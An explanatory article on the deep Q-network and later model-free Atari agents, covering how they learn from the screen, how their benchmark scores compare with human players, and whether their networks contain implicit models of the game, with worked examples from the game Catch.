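# Model-free deep reinforcement learning on Atari, and whether its agents learn implicit models of their environments

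## What is a model-free agent, and what would count as an implicit model?

Model-free reinforcement learning methods train a computer program, called the agent, to act well by having it try actions, receive a numerical reward and adjust its behaviour. These methods never estimate how the environment will change in response to an action. Deep versions store what the agent has learned in a neural network with many layers. The best-known is the deep Q-network (DQN), which DeepMind developed between 2013 and 2015. It learned to play dozens of Atari 2600 games from the images on the screen. An agent that reliably returns a fast ball looks as though it knows where the ball is going. Researchers have studied whether it does, and in what sense of "know", with both experiments and theorems.

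### States, actions and values in a paddle game

A small game called Catch can introduce the vocabulary. Sabatelli and Geurts (2021) trained a DQN agent on it in *On The Transferability of Deep-Q Networks*. The game is played on a 21-by-21 grid. A ball falls from the top one row per time step, drifting sideways by up to two columns per step and bouncing off the walls. The agent controls a five-cell-wide paddle on the bottom row.

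The state is everything about the current situation that affects what happens next: the ball's cell, its sideways speed and the paddle's position. A single image doesn't show the speed. The agent has three actions: move the paddle one cell left, move it one cell right or leave it alone. It receives a reward of 1 for a catch and 0 for a miss, and either ends the episode. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state.

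Rewards that arrive later usually count for less. A reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γ^(k−1), where γ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a catch three steps away is worth 0.81 and a catch twenty steps away about 0.14. The Q-value of an action in a state is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows a given policy. Suppose the ball will land in three steps and the paddle can reach it only by moving left at every step. If the agent plays perfectly after the first step, "left" has a Q-value of 0.81, and the other two actions have a Q-value of 0.

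The remaining ingredient is the transition function, or dynamics, written P(s'|s,a): the probability of each next state s' after action a in state s. In Catch, once the ball is moving, one next state has probability 1 and all others have probability 0. Other games involve chance. For the best possible policy, the Bellman equation ties the Q-values to the dynamics:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[\,r(s,a,s')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\,\bigr]$$

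The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. If the episode ends on that step, the discounted value is zero.

### Learning with and without a model

An agent that has the transition function can compute the right-hand side of that equation directly, or simulate games and learn from those. Researchers call such an agent model-based, whether its designers supplied the dynamics or it learned them with a component built for the purpose. A model-free agent has no such component. If it learns Q-values, it takes an action, observes the actual next state and reward, and moves its estimate of Q(s,a) a little toward the total they imply. Next states occur in proportion to their probability, so averaging over many repetitions approximates the sum, and the agent never needs an estimate of P. DQN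 does this with a convolutional network that takes in screen images. Other model-free agents adjust the policy itself.

"Model-free" therefore describes the learning algorithm. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) notes that the field usually treats the choice between model-based and model-free algorithms as one of method, and attributes the greater popularity of model-free algorithms to their simplicity and scalability. That choice doesn't determine what the network learns internally. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good, so if working out where the ball will land improves the outputs, the network could learn an internal stage that does this, though the algorithm doesn't guarantee it.

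Finding out whether a model-free agent has learned a model requires looking inside it, whereas the designers of a model-based agent have already decided where its model sits. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) draw this contrast in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, and they point to navigation agents, trained without a model, in which Wijmans and colleagues reported evidence of internal maps.

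### Probes and interventions

The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict a chosen fact from a network's activations (the numbers its internal units produce in response to an input). The network's weights stay fixed during this training. To probe a Catch agent for the ball's column, researchers would record its activations in many positions, label each with the true column, fit a linear classifier to some of them and test it on the rest. High accuracy means that the activations carry the information, though the agent may not use it to choose actions.

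Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* that probes can read information from a language network that its task does not require. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. Probes still read tense from these networks with 78 to 83% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, and did about as well as on networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. In a separate comparison, probes reached 60 to 63% on networks that started from random vectors, still above chance.

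An Atari agent that starts from random weights has no pretrained word vectors, but its screen input already shows the ball. *Excess Separability* (2026), summarising this literature, points out that a sufficiently powerful probe can recover any property that is computable from the input. Accuracy therefore means little without a baseline, such as the same probe trained on scrambled labels. For a game agent, an untrained copy of the network is another sensible baseline. A linear probe's failure is also hard to interpret, since the information may be present in a form the probe can't decode.

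An intervention is a deliberate change to the activations to see whether behaviour changes. Li and colleagues give the example of a network that Radford and colleagues trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked whether the review was favourable. The network wrote negative text when the researchers held that unit at zero and positive text when they held it at one. In Catch, an experimenter could overwrite the part of the activations that encodes "ball in column 4" with the pattern for column 15 and watch where the paddle goes. If the paddle heads for column 15, the agent uses that information. If it doesn't, the network may hold a second copy elsewhere. Crude edits can also push activations into a range that never occurred in training, so a careful experimenter compares the result with that of random edits of the same size.

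### Four claims that go by one name

Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, complains that researchers use "world model" inconsistently, sometimes for an explicit dynamics function that can simulate the future and sometimes for any internal representation that captures predictive regularities. "Implicit model" is similarly ambiguous. The claim that a model-free agent has one may mean any of four things, each requiring different evidence: that the network holds state information, that it holds transition information, that an observer can recover a model from the agent's outputs, or that the agent plans at decision time.

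State information consists of facts about the present, such as the ball's column. A probe that beats its baselines is enough to show that the network holds this information, and an intervention can show that the agent uses it, but neither implies that the agent makes predictions. In the version of Catch in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the ball falls straight down, so moving the paddle toward the ball's current column is an optimal policy. This policy requires only the current columns of the ball and paddle, so a perfect score is not evidence that the agent predicts anything.

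The same rule of chasing the ball fails in Sabatelli and Geurts's version, because the ball can move two columns per step and the paddle only one. If the ball starts in the top left corner and heads right at full speed, with the paddle in the middle, it reaches the right wall after ten steps and is back at the left wall when it lands. By then the chasing paddle is about eight columns away. The DQN agent caught close to 100% of the balls in this version, so it was probably doing something better than chasing. It may not have been forecasting, though, because the game has fewer than 40,000 combinations of ball position, ball speed and paddle position, and a network could have learned good responses to them case by case.

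Transition information concerns what will follow from an action, such as where the paddle and ball will be after a step left. The natural way to look for it is to train a probe to predict facts about the next state, then test it on actions the agent would not have chosen as well as on those it would. Away from the walls, though, the ball's next column is its present column plus its speed, so a linear probe can do the addition itself and appear to find a prediction in a network that represents only the present state. The column where the ball lands after a bounce is a better target, because simple addition doesn't give it.

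A network that computes the column where the ball will land and steers toward it has information about the ball's future, but it doesn't plan, because it computes one number and never compares alternative courses of action. An observer also couldn't reconstruct the game from the network's Q-values. When the paddle has time to spare, all three actions have the same Q-value, so the observer couldn't even tell from these values which action moves the paddle which way. Many different dynamics would produce the same Q-values, a situation known as value equivalence.

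A recoverable model is a transition function that an outside observer can compute from the agent's Q-values or choices. Showing that an agent has one requires an extraction procedure whose output matches the true dynamics, and some assurance that the match comes from the agent rather than from assumptions built into the procedure. Extraction is far easier when the agent has been trained on many goals. Suppose the agent has learned Q-values for every goal of the form "be in state s' after one step", with a reward of 1 for success and the episode ending after that step. The Q-value of action a in state s is then exactly P(s'|s,a), so the observer can read the dynamics directly from the Q-values. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Goldie and Richens, 2026) proves a more general result for value-based agents trained on a sufficiently rich set of rewards, and *General agents contain world models*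 (2025) argues for a related conclusion about agents that can reach long-horizon goals.

But the agent in this example could be a plain table. Given a goal, it looks up the row for the current state and takes the action with the highest number. The observer recovers a complete model of Catch from the table, although the agent never uses a model to choose its actions.

Decision-time planning means choosing an action by considering possible action sequences and evaluating their predicted consequences. In Catch, a planning agent would consider a sequence such as "left, left, stay", predict where the paddle and ball would end up, compare the result with those of other sequences, and act on the best one. Skilled play doesn't establish that an agent plans, because a lookup table can play just as well. Better evidence would be activations that encode a sequence of future moves before the agent makes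 them, interventions on that sequence that change the later moves to match, and choices that improve when the agent has more time to compute. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines probes, interventions and behavioural tests to look for such evidence in an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

The four claims are only roughly ordered from weak to strong. An agent might plan with a bad model, such as one that leaves out the walls, and so miss every ball that bounces off them. An agent can have a recoverable model even if a simple probe finds no transition information in a particular layer. And a model-based agent can use its model only during training and then act by lookup, without planning at decision time.

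### A formal definition of a world model

Li and colleagues set out to replace the informal talk with criteria that an experimenter can check. They start from a world W and an observation function α that turns the world into input data X. The network f maps X to outputs Y, and they split it at some layer, so that f₁ computes the activations Z from the input and f₂ computes the output from Z. The activations contain a world model M if there are two functions, φ₁ from the world to M and g from the activations to M, such that

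$$\varphi_1 = g\circ f_1\circ\alpha$$

Both functions must come from classes of "simple" functions fixed in advance. For Catch, W is the state inside the game program, α draws the picture, M might be the ball's column, φ₁ reads that column from the program, and g is a linear probe. The equation requires the probe's reading to match the true column. In practice, the authors accept a good approximation. They warn that a network may mix a partial world model with brittle shortcuts, as researchers found in a network that plays Othello.

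This condition alone is easy to satisfy, so they add others. A world model counts as "learned" only if no equally simple function could compute it directly from the input. In the basic version of the game Catch, the input is a binary grid with a one-pixel ball. Multiplying each pixel above the bottom row by its column number and adding the results gives the ball's column. This is a linear function of the image, so a network that only passes along the ball's column has not learned a world model in this sense. Sabatelli and Geurts also built a version with random values in the cells around the ball and paddle, so that this sum no longer gives the ball's column. Their DQN agent again learned to catch nearly every ball.

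A world model is "emergent" if no simple function can compute it from the network's output. If one could, the task would force the network to represent it. The ball's height in Catch is a doubtful case. An action that guarantees a catch has a Q-value of γ^(k−1), where k is the number of steps left, so the height can be computed from accurate Q-values.

A world model is "causal" if it determines some aspect of the agent's output, such as which way the paddle moves, and "causally complete" if it determines the whole output. Interventions can test for both properties.

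Of the four claims, Li and colleagues' definition covers only the one about state information, and its causal condition adds that the network uses that information. They leave the effects of actions to future work, so a network could meet every condition without holding any transition information. They also rule out judging from behaviour alone. In their view, a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a lookup table has no model of the game. Whether an agent has a recoverable model, by contrast, depends only on its Q-values or choices, regardless of how the agent produces them. The table of one-step goals in Catch therefore has a recoverable model, although it doesn't meet Li and colleagues' definition.

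## How does DQN learn to play from the screen?

DeepMind published DQN in two versions. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu et al., 2013) trained it on seven games in the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), the software that presents Atari 2600 games to learning agents and serves as the standard Atari benchmark. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu et al., 2015) used a larger network and a more stable training procedure, and tested DQN on 49 games. Each version uses one architecture for all its games but trains a separate network from scratch on each game.

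### From one frame to one move

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The console draws 60 frames a second, each 210 pixels high and 160 wide, from a palette of 128 colours. The 2015 version of DQN first compares a frame with the one before it and keeps the higher value at every pixel. This removes the flicker in games that draw some objects only on even frames and others only on odd frames, because the console can display only a few moving objects at once. The program then keeps only the brightness of each pixel and shrinks the picture to 84 by 84 pixels.

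DQN chooses an action on every fourth frame and repeats it on the three frames it skips, which gives it 15 decisions a second. Running the console emulator forward takes far less computation than running the network, so frame skipping lets the agent play roughly four times as many games in the same computing time. The 2013 version didn't merge neighbouring frames, so in Space Invaders the blinking lasers were invisible to an agent looking at every fourth frame. The team switched to every third frame for that game alone.

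A single processed frame shows where the ball is but not where it is heading, so the network takes a stack of four frames as input. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017), which draws on the original code, notes that these are the last four frames the agent sees, not the last four the console draws. The oldest frame in the stack therefore comes twelve console frames, or a fifth of a second, before the newest.

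The stack goes into a convolutional layer, which slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture and records how strongly each patch matches each filter. The first layer of the 2015 network has 32 filters. Each covers 8 by 8 pixels in all four frames, so it can respond to a bright spot moving right as easily as to a stationary edge. The second layer applies 64 filters of 4 by 4 to the first layer's output, and the third applies 64 filters of 3 by 3 to the second's. After each of these layers, the network replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets it compute nonlinear functions of the image.

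A unit in the last convolutional layer depends on a patch of only 36 by 36 pixels. When the ball is near the top of the screen and the paddle is at the bottom, no such unit covers both. The next layer is the first where a single unit can combine their positions, because each of its 512 units receives input from every part of the picture. A final linear layer turns those 512 numbers into one Q-value for each valid action, and the games have between 4 and 18 valid actions. DQN computes all its Q-values in a single run of the network, while some earlier systems took the action as part of the input and needed a separate run for each one.

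The agent picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value. This rule, called ε-greedy, keeps the agent gathering experience of actions that currently have low Q-values. During training, ε starts at 1, falls steadily to 0.1 over the first million frames and stays there. Both teams set ε to 0.05 when they measured scores.

| | 2013 version | 2015 version |
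|---|---|---|
| Frame preparation | Greyscale, shrink to 110 × 84, crop to 84 × 84 | Maximum over two frames, brightness only, shrink to 84 × 84 |
| Convolutional layers | 16 filters of 8 × 8, then 32 of 4 × 4 | 32 of 8 × 8, then 64 of 4 × 4, then 64 of 3 × 3 |
| Units in the layer before the output | 256 | 512 |
| Frame skipping | Every fourth frame, or every third in Space Invaders | Every fourth frame |
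| Training per game | 10 million frames | 50 million frames |

The 50 million frames amount to about 38 days of play. The 38-day figure is correct only if the 50 million counts just the frames the agent sees, so the console produced about 200 million.

### One update, worked through

Each decision yields a record with four parts: the stack s before the action, the action a, the reward r and the stack s' that followed. Q-learning, which *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020) credits to Watkins and Dayan, uses such a record to correct an old estimate:

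$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\,\bigl[\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

The step size α is a small positive number, and r + γ max Q(s',a') is the target. Suppose the agent moves left in Breakout just as the ball breaks a brick, and receives a reward of 1. The highest Q-value for the next stack is 2.0 and the discount factor is 0.99, as in the 2015 version. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 2.0 = 2.98. If the network's current estimate for "left" is 2.5, the error is 0.48. With α = 0.1, an agent that kept its Q-values in a table would change the entry from 2.5 to 2.548.

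A table is hopeless for Atari. In lecture slides, Machado puts the number of states in Breakout alone at between one billion and 100 billion, and an agent with a table would have to learn about each of them separately. DQN adjusts its network's weights θ instead, to reduce the average squared error over stored records. In the 2015 version the loss is

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim D}\Bigl[\bigl(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a';\theta^-)-Q(s,a;\theta)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

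where D is the collection of stored records and θ⁻ is an older copy of the weights. The squared error in the example is about 0.23. Gradient descent treats the target as a fixed number and nudges θ so that the output for "left" rises. The other actions contribute no error, because the agent didn't try them on that occasion, but their Q-values shift too, since all the outputs share the same earlier layers. So do the Q-values of similar-looking screens. This is how the network generalises to screens it has never met.

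If the episode ends on that step, the target is the reward alone. In games with a life counter, the 2015 version treats the loss of a life as the end of an episode during training. A move that loses the ball in Breakout therefore has a target of 0, even if the player has lives left.

Because points vary enormously between games, both versions count every gain in score as 1 and every loss as −1 during training. This reward clipping made it possible to use one learning rate for all games. However, the agent can't distinguish a large reward from a small one, so it learns to score often, which doesn't always produce the highest score. Clipping also limits the Q-values. With rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, no true Q-value can exceed 100. The same discount factor makes a reward 70 decisions away, less than five seconds of play, count for about half as much as an immediate one.

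In 2015 Mnih and colleagues also limited the error in each update to between −1 and 1, so that a single record with a large error could not change the weights too much. The error of 0.48 in the example is within this range. If the ball had been lost and the target had been 0, the error would have been −2.5, and the update would have used −1 instead.

### Experience replay and the target network

Q-learning with a table converges on the correct values under suitable conditions, but with a neural network it has no such guarantee, and its estimates can grow without limit. One reason is that successive frames are nearly identical, so an agent that learned from each frame as it arrived would make many almost identical corrections in a row. The agent's behaviour also determines its data. If "left" currently has the highest Q-value, the agent drifts left and collects records mainly from the left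 of the screen. A change in the weights that favours "right" then abruptly changes the data, which can in turn change the weights again.

Experience replay addresses both problems. The agent keeps its most recent million records in a memory and trains on random batches of 32, so each batch mixes moments from many games and many earlier policies. Before training starts, the original code fills part of the memory with 50,000 random steps. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* reports that the code then makes one update for every four steps of play, so each record is used in about eight updates on average. Q-learning can learn from records of old behaviour because its target uses the next action the network rates highest, whatever the agent did next. *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (2019) argues that this memory has much in common with a learned model.

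Another difficulty is that the network being trained also computes its own targets. Suppose the update in the example raises the estimate for "left" from 2.5 to 2.7. The next screen looks much the same, so its best Q-value may also rise, from 2.0 to 2.2. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × 2.2 = 3.178, and the error has only fallen from 0.48 to 0.478. If this continues, the values can spiral upward. The 2015 version therefore computes targets with a separate target network, the older copy θ⁻ in the loss. *Averaged-DQN* (2016), which used the 2015 settings, refreshed this copy every 10,000 steps. Between refreshes, the target in the example stays at 2.98, and the same update cuts the error to 0.28.

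The 2013 version had replay but no target network, and the team saw no runaway values on its seven games. To find out how much each component contributes, Mnih and colleagues trained the 2015 version on five games with replay and the target network switched on or off. Each run lasted 10 million frames. They tried three learning rates and reported the highest average score per episode. Parr (2025), in *DQN and Atari Games*, gives the scores in rounded form:

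| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 29 | 142 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,103 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 276 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

Replay makes the larger difference in four of the five games. On Breakout, Enduro and Space Invaders, replay alone reaches at least three quarters of the full agent's score. On Seaquest, the target network alone did slightly better than replay alone, and the two together scored nearly three times as much as either. These scores are the best from runs a fifth as long as the main ones. The team had also tuned its settings on three of the five games, presumably with the complete agent, which may have put the stripped-down versions at a disadvantage.

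The convolutional network matters too. With a single linear layer in its place, the learner scored 62 on Enduro and 3 on Breakout, while the full DQN scored 1,006 and 317 (Brunskill, 2022, *Lecture 6*). This comparison is fair because the linear learner also had replay and the target network, according to the caption in the 2015 paper. Brunskill remarks that a deep network alone sometimes made things worse, since it scored only 29 on Enduro, but that network had neither replay nor a target network, so its score isn't directly comparable with the linear learner's.

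Neither component corrects the target's upward bias. Suppose two next actions are both truly worth 2.0, but the network estimates them at 1.8 and 2.3. The target uses the maximum, 2.3, so overestimates enter it more often than underestimates. *Rainbow* (2017) combines several later improvements to DQN, including Double DQN, which reduces this bias by separating the choice of the next action from the estimate of its value.

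### What the design supplies and leaves out

Mnih and colleagues list the prior knowledge they built in: the fact that the input consists of images, the score, the number of available actions and the number of lives left. The agent isn't told which action moves the paddle left or which pixels are the ball, so it has to learn both from the results of its actions.

DQN's designers made velocity computable from the input by stacking frames. If the ball is in columns 40, 42, 44 and 46 of successive frames, subtraction shows that it is moving right at two columns per decision. A probe that reads velocity from DQN's activations might therefore be doing the subtraction itself, as with the ball's next column in Catch.

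DQN has no memory beyond those four frames. It computes its activations from the current stack alone, so an enemy that left the screen half a second ago has no effect on the Q-values unless it left some visible trace. *On Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs* (2018) tests agents on Hausknecht and Stone's version of the games, which exposes this limit by blacking out the whole screen at random. If each frame has a one-in-two chance of being black, an average of five stacks in sixteen contain at most one visible frame, and no network could work out the ball's velocity from those.

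The loss also has no term for predicting the next frame. The replay memory stores the next stack of frames, but training uses it only to compute the target, which is one number. DQN could therefore minimize its loss without being able to predict any of the 7,056 pixels in the next processed frame.

### The tunnel in Breakout

Accurate Q-values nevertheless depend on what actions lead to. In the best-known example, DQN learned to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall in Breakout and send the ball through it. The ball then bounces around behind the wall and destroys many bricks without further help from the paddle. Google's *From Pixels to Actions* (2015) calls this strategy "surprisingly far-sighted".

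In 2015 Mnih and colleagues plotted the network's highest Q-value for each screen, which is its estimate of the screen's value, during such a game. The value is about 17 while the agent clears the lowest bricks, with a small peak at every brick. It climbs to about 21 when the ball is about to break through to the top, before the extra rewards have arrived, and passes 23 once the ball is through. For comparison, a steady rate of one brick every six decisions would give a value of 17, and one every four or five would give 23.

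A similar plot for Pong, a table-tennis game, shows the value of each action separately. While the ball is moving toward the agent's paddle, all actions have a value of about 0.7. A moment later, when the paddle has to move up to meet the ball, the value of "up" stays high but the value of "down" drops to −0.9, close to the −1 the agent receives for losing a point. After the paddle hits the ball, the value rises and approaches 1 as the ball reaches the opponent's edge of the screen. In the 2013 paper's plot for Seaquest, a submarine game, the value jumps when an enemy appears, peaks just before a torpedo hits it, and then falls back.

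These curves rise and fall ahead of the rewards, so the Q-values contain information about future rewards. However, the curves come from a handful of illustrative episodes, and they show the network's predictions without the discounted rewards that followed. The shape of the Breakout curve is therefore better evidence than its height, which the upward bias in the target may have inflated.

The agent can also learn to dig the tunnel without foreseeing anything while it plays. Early in training, a ball sometimes gets behind the wall by luck, and the agent quickly earns many rewards. Updates on those records raise the Q-values of screens with the ball behind the wall. When the agent later trains on a record whose next screen is one of these, the target is high, so the screen just before the breakthrough gains value, then the one before that, and eventually the screens with a half-dug tunnel.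 After that, the agent only has to pick the action with the highest Q-value for the current screen. The game's dynamics shaped those Q-values, because every target came from a next screen that the game produced.

The network might still compute something like the ball's path when it computes the Q-values, but we can't tell from the Q-values alone whether it does. In Pong, a value of −0.9 for "down" means that the point is probably lost, but the value would be the same whether the ball was going to pass just above the paddle or far above it.

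## How well do model-free agents play Atari, and what do the scores show?

In 2013 DQN beat an expert human player at Breakout, Enduro and Pong, three of the seven games it learned. Mnih and colleagues used the human's median score after about two hours of play on each game. They also measured a policy that picks actions at random, which shows how many points a player can get without skill.

| Game | Random play | Human | DQN | DQN, human-normalised |
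|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 31 | 168 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | −3 | 20 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 368 | 470 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 7,456 | 4,092 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 3,690 | 581 | 11% |
| Q\*bert | 157 | 18,900 | 1,952 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 28,010 | 1,705 | 6% |

The last column is the human-normalised score, which puts all games on one scale. Random play counts as 0 and the human as 100%:

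$$\text{human-normalised score}=\frac{\text{agent's score}-\text{random score}}{\text{human score}-\text{random score}}$$

Raw scores can't be compared between games, since the largest possible win in Pong is 21 points, while a good Seaquest player scores tens of thousands. Mnih and colleagues described DQN as close to human performance on Beam Rider, but its score was only about halfway between those of random play and the human. They thought Q\*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders were harder because these games require long-term strategies.

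The 2015 version of DQN averaged 401.2 points on Breakout, compared with 1.7 for random play and 31.8 for a professional games tester. Its human-normalised score is (401.2 − 1.7)/(31.8 − 1.7), or about 1,327%. According to Google, the evaluation used 30 episodes per game with different starting conditions. The DeepMind team judged DQN's level comparable to the tester's across all 49 games. DQN reached more than 75% of the tester's score on 29 of them.

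On Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player explores a labyrinth, DQN scored zero. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) lists it among the games where a player may need hundreds of actions to reach the first reward. DQN's random moves almost never get that far. If every record in its memory has a reward of 0, every target is 0.99 times the network's estimate for the next screen. The only values consistent with this are all zero, so no action has a higher value than any other. DQN failed because it found no rewards to learn from, so its score doesn't show whether its network could have represented the labyrinth.

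### From Rainbow to MEME

Researchers later settled on a set of 57 games, and they usually summarise an agent by its mean or median human-normalised score. One very high score can distort the mean. DQN's seven scores from 2013 have a mean of 143%, although the agent scored below the human on four games. Without Breakout, the mean is 73%. The median of all seven is 53%. Badia and colleagues also report a capped mean, which counts any score above 100% as 100%, so a huge score on one game can't make up for a failure on another. DQN's capped mean would be 54%.

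*Rainbow* combined six extensions of DQN in one agent. One of them, prioritised replay, trains more often on the records where the network's estimate was furthest off. Another makes the network predict how likely each possible total reward is, whereas DQN predicts only the average. This gives the agent more information about future rewards, but the network still doesn't predict the next screen. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) puts Rainbow's median at about 200% and its mean at about 800%.

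R2D2 (Recurrent Replay Distributed DQN) followed in 2018. Many copies of the agent play at once and send their experience to a shared replay memory. R2D2's network is recurrent, meaning it carries some activations forward from one step to the next. Its actions can therefore depend on things that left the screen long ago, unlike those of DQN, which receives only four frames. R2D2 beat the human reference on 52 games, but it often learned nothing on the games where it fell short.

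Badia and colleagues designed Agent57 for the games that still defeated such agents. Some of these games require long exploration before any reward appears. Agent57 handles them with a technique from an earlier agent, Never Give Up, which adds a bonus for novelty to the game's own reward:

$$r_j = r^{e} + \beta_j\, r^{i}$$

Here r^e is the reward from the game, r^i is the novelty bonus, and β_j is the bonus's weight. The bonus is high when a screen differs from those earlier in the same episode, and higher still when such screens have been rare throughout training. The agent can therefore learn from the bonus in Montezuma's Revenge before it scores any points. It learns 32 policies, each with its own β and discount factor.

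Never Give Up gathered equal amounts of experience with all its policies. Agent57 instead has a controller that picks a policy at the start of each episode based on each policy's recent scores. It also uses separate networks to estimate the game's reward and the novelty bonus, because the two can conflict. Badia and colleagues illustrate this with an empty 15-by-15 room in which picking up a coin earns a reward and ends the episode. The best policy for the game's reward is to go straight to the coin, while the best policy for novelty is to avoid it and visit every other square. With a single network, the coin-collecting policy got worse as the bonus grew, but separate networks made it far more robust.

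Skiing is hard because the reward comes long after the actions that earn it. The player receives the whole reward at the end of the run, based on the time taken plus five seconds for every missed gate. With DQN's discount factor of 0.99, a reward loses half its weight in less than five seconds, so missing an early gate hardly changes the Q-values. Agent57's controller can choose discount factors of up to 0.9999, at which a reward takes nearly eight minutes to lose half its weight. R2D2 also beat the human at Skiing with a discount factor of 0.9999, but this setting made it unstable across the full set of games.

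Agent57 passed the human reference on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of continuous play, to pass it on all 57. Skiing was the last. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEME, a revised version of Agent57 that passed the human reference on all 57 games within 390 million frames, or 75 days of play. MEME needed fewer frames than Agent57 on every game, from 9 times fewer on Road Runner to 721 times fewer on Skiing.

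When Kapturowski and colleagues removed MEME's new components one at a time on eight games, the change to the target network mattered most. In DQN, the target network slows the spread of new information from one screen's value to the value of the screen before it. MEME computes its targets with the current network and uses the older copy only to limit how far the estimates can drift. Suppose the older copy's estimate for "left" is 2.5, the current network's is 2.9, and the permitted gap is 0.3. A target of 3.2 would push the current estimate further from the older one, so MEME leaves that record out of the update. A target of 2.6 would bring the estimate back, so MEME learns from it. MEME also uses each record to train all its policies, whereas Agent57 trains only the policy that collected it.

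The table counts frames drawn by the console. The R2D2 scores come from Badia and colleagues' own runs.

| Agent | Training frames per game | Games above the human reference | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | 200 million | above 75% on 29 of 49 | – | – |
| Rainbow (2017) | 200 million | – | about 200% | about 800% |
| R2D2 (2018) | – | 52 of 57 | 1,936% | 4,622% |
| Agent57 (2020) | 90 billion | 57 of 57 | 1,933% | 4,766% |
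| MEME (2022) | 200 million | 54 of 57 | 848% | 3,305% |
| MEME (2022) | 1 billion | 57 of 57 | 1,185% | 4,087% |

R2D2 and Agent57 have almost the same median, but Agent57 beats the reference on five more games, which is reflected in its capped mean of 100%, compared with 94% for R2D2. The model-based agent MuZero has a higher mean than either, at 5,662%, but beats the reference on only 51 games. Its score of 27,469% on Beam Rider contributes 482 percentage points to that mean. MEME needs far less play than Agent57, but its final median and mean are lower.

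Some of the teams' choices make their results look better than a stricter test would. Badia and colleagues report the highest average scores their agents reached at any point in training, so lucky peaks can inflate the results. Kapturowski and colleagues tuned MEME's settings on eight games, including Skiing, Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!, three of the hardest for earlier agents. MEME's perfect count of 57 therefore includes games that were used to tune it.

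MEME's scores date from 2022 and may no longer be the record. Work on the benchmark has continued, and in 2025 *Nature* published a paper on reinforcement learning algorithms discovered by machine.

### How strong is the human reference?

A human-normalised score of 100% represents very different levels of skill in different games. In Breakout, the human tester averaged 31.8 points, about 7% of the 448 points earned by clearing one screen of bricks. DQN's score of 1,327% is relative to that average. In Skiing, random play scores −17,098.1, the human tester scored −4,336.9, and the best possible score is −3,272, so even a perfect run would be only 108%.

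Toromanoff and colleagues compared agents with human world records instead of the tester, and found records for 58 of their 61 games. On the usual scale, the median world record is about 4,400% and the mean about 99,300%. When they set the record in each game to 100%, Rainbow's published scores had a median of 4.2%, and the agent beat the record in two games. Agent57, a later and much stronger agent, has a median of 1,933% on the usual scale, less than half the median record. That comparison is rough, because the two sets of games differ slightly.

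A world record is a severe standard because it is the best score anyone has registered, while an agent's score is an average over many games. Record holders have also played for hours, whereas researchers usually stop an agent's game after 5 or 30 minutes. In easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro, the agent never dies, so its score grows roughly in proportion to the time allowed. However, the time limit explains little of the gap between agents and record holders. When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under stricter rules, its median score was 2.61% of the world record with a 30-minute limit and 2.83% with practically no limit. Rainbow beat the record in one game with the 30-minute limit and in three without it.

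*A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) argues that a superhuman agent should surpass people in learning efficiency as well as final performance. By that standard, these agents are far behind. The human expert in 2013 had two hours of practice, or 432,000 frames, while MEME needed about 900 times as many frames to pass the human reference score on every game. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agent, because a person already knows that ladders can be climbed and skulls are dangerous.

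An agent can also score low for reasons other than ignorance of the game. Toromanoff and colleagues found that their agent avoided strikes in Bowling. Ten strikes in a row earn a single reward of 300 points, which reward clipping reduces to 1, so the agent did better by knocking the pins down one by one. In Bank Heist, bonuses reappear when the player changes level, and the agent learned to collect the same bonus over and over until time ran out. The Bowling policy is right for the clipped rewards, and the Bank Heist loop at least earned steady rewards, so an agent with detailed information about the dynamics might play the same way.

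The agents' failure in River Raid is more telling. Shooting a fuel container earns points at once, while picking it up lets the player fly for longer. The agents didn't treat the containers as worth collecting, and they died quickly. An agent that foresaw running out of fuel should have done better, even on the clipped rewards. Toromanoff and colleagues think the agents made this mistake because they lack the basic knowledge that human players bring to the game.

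### Memorised moves and sticky actions

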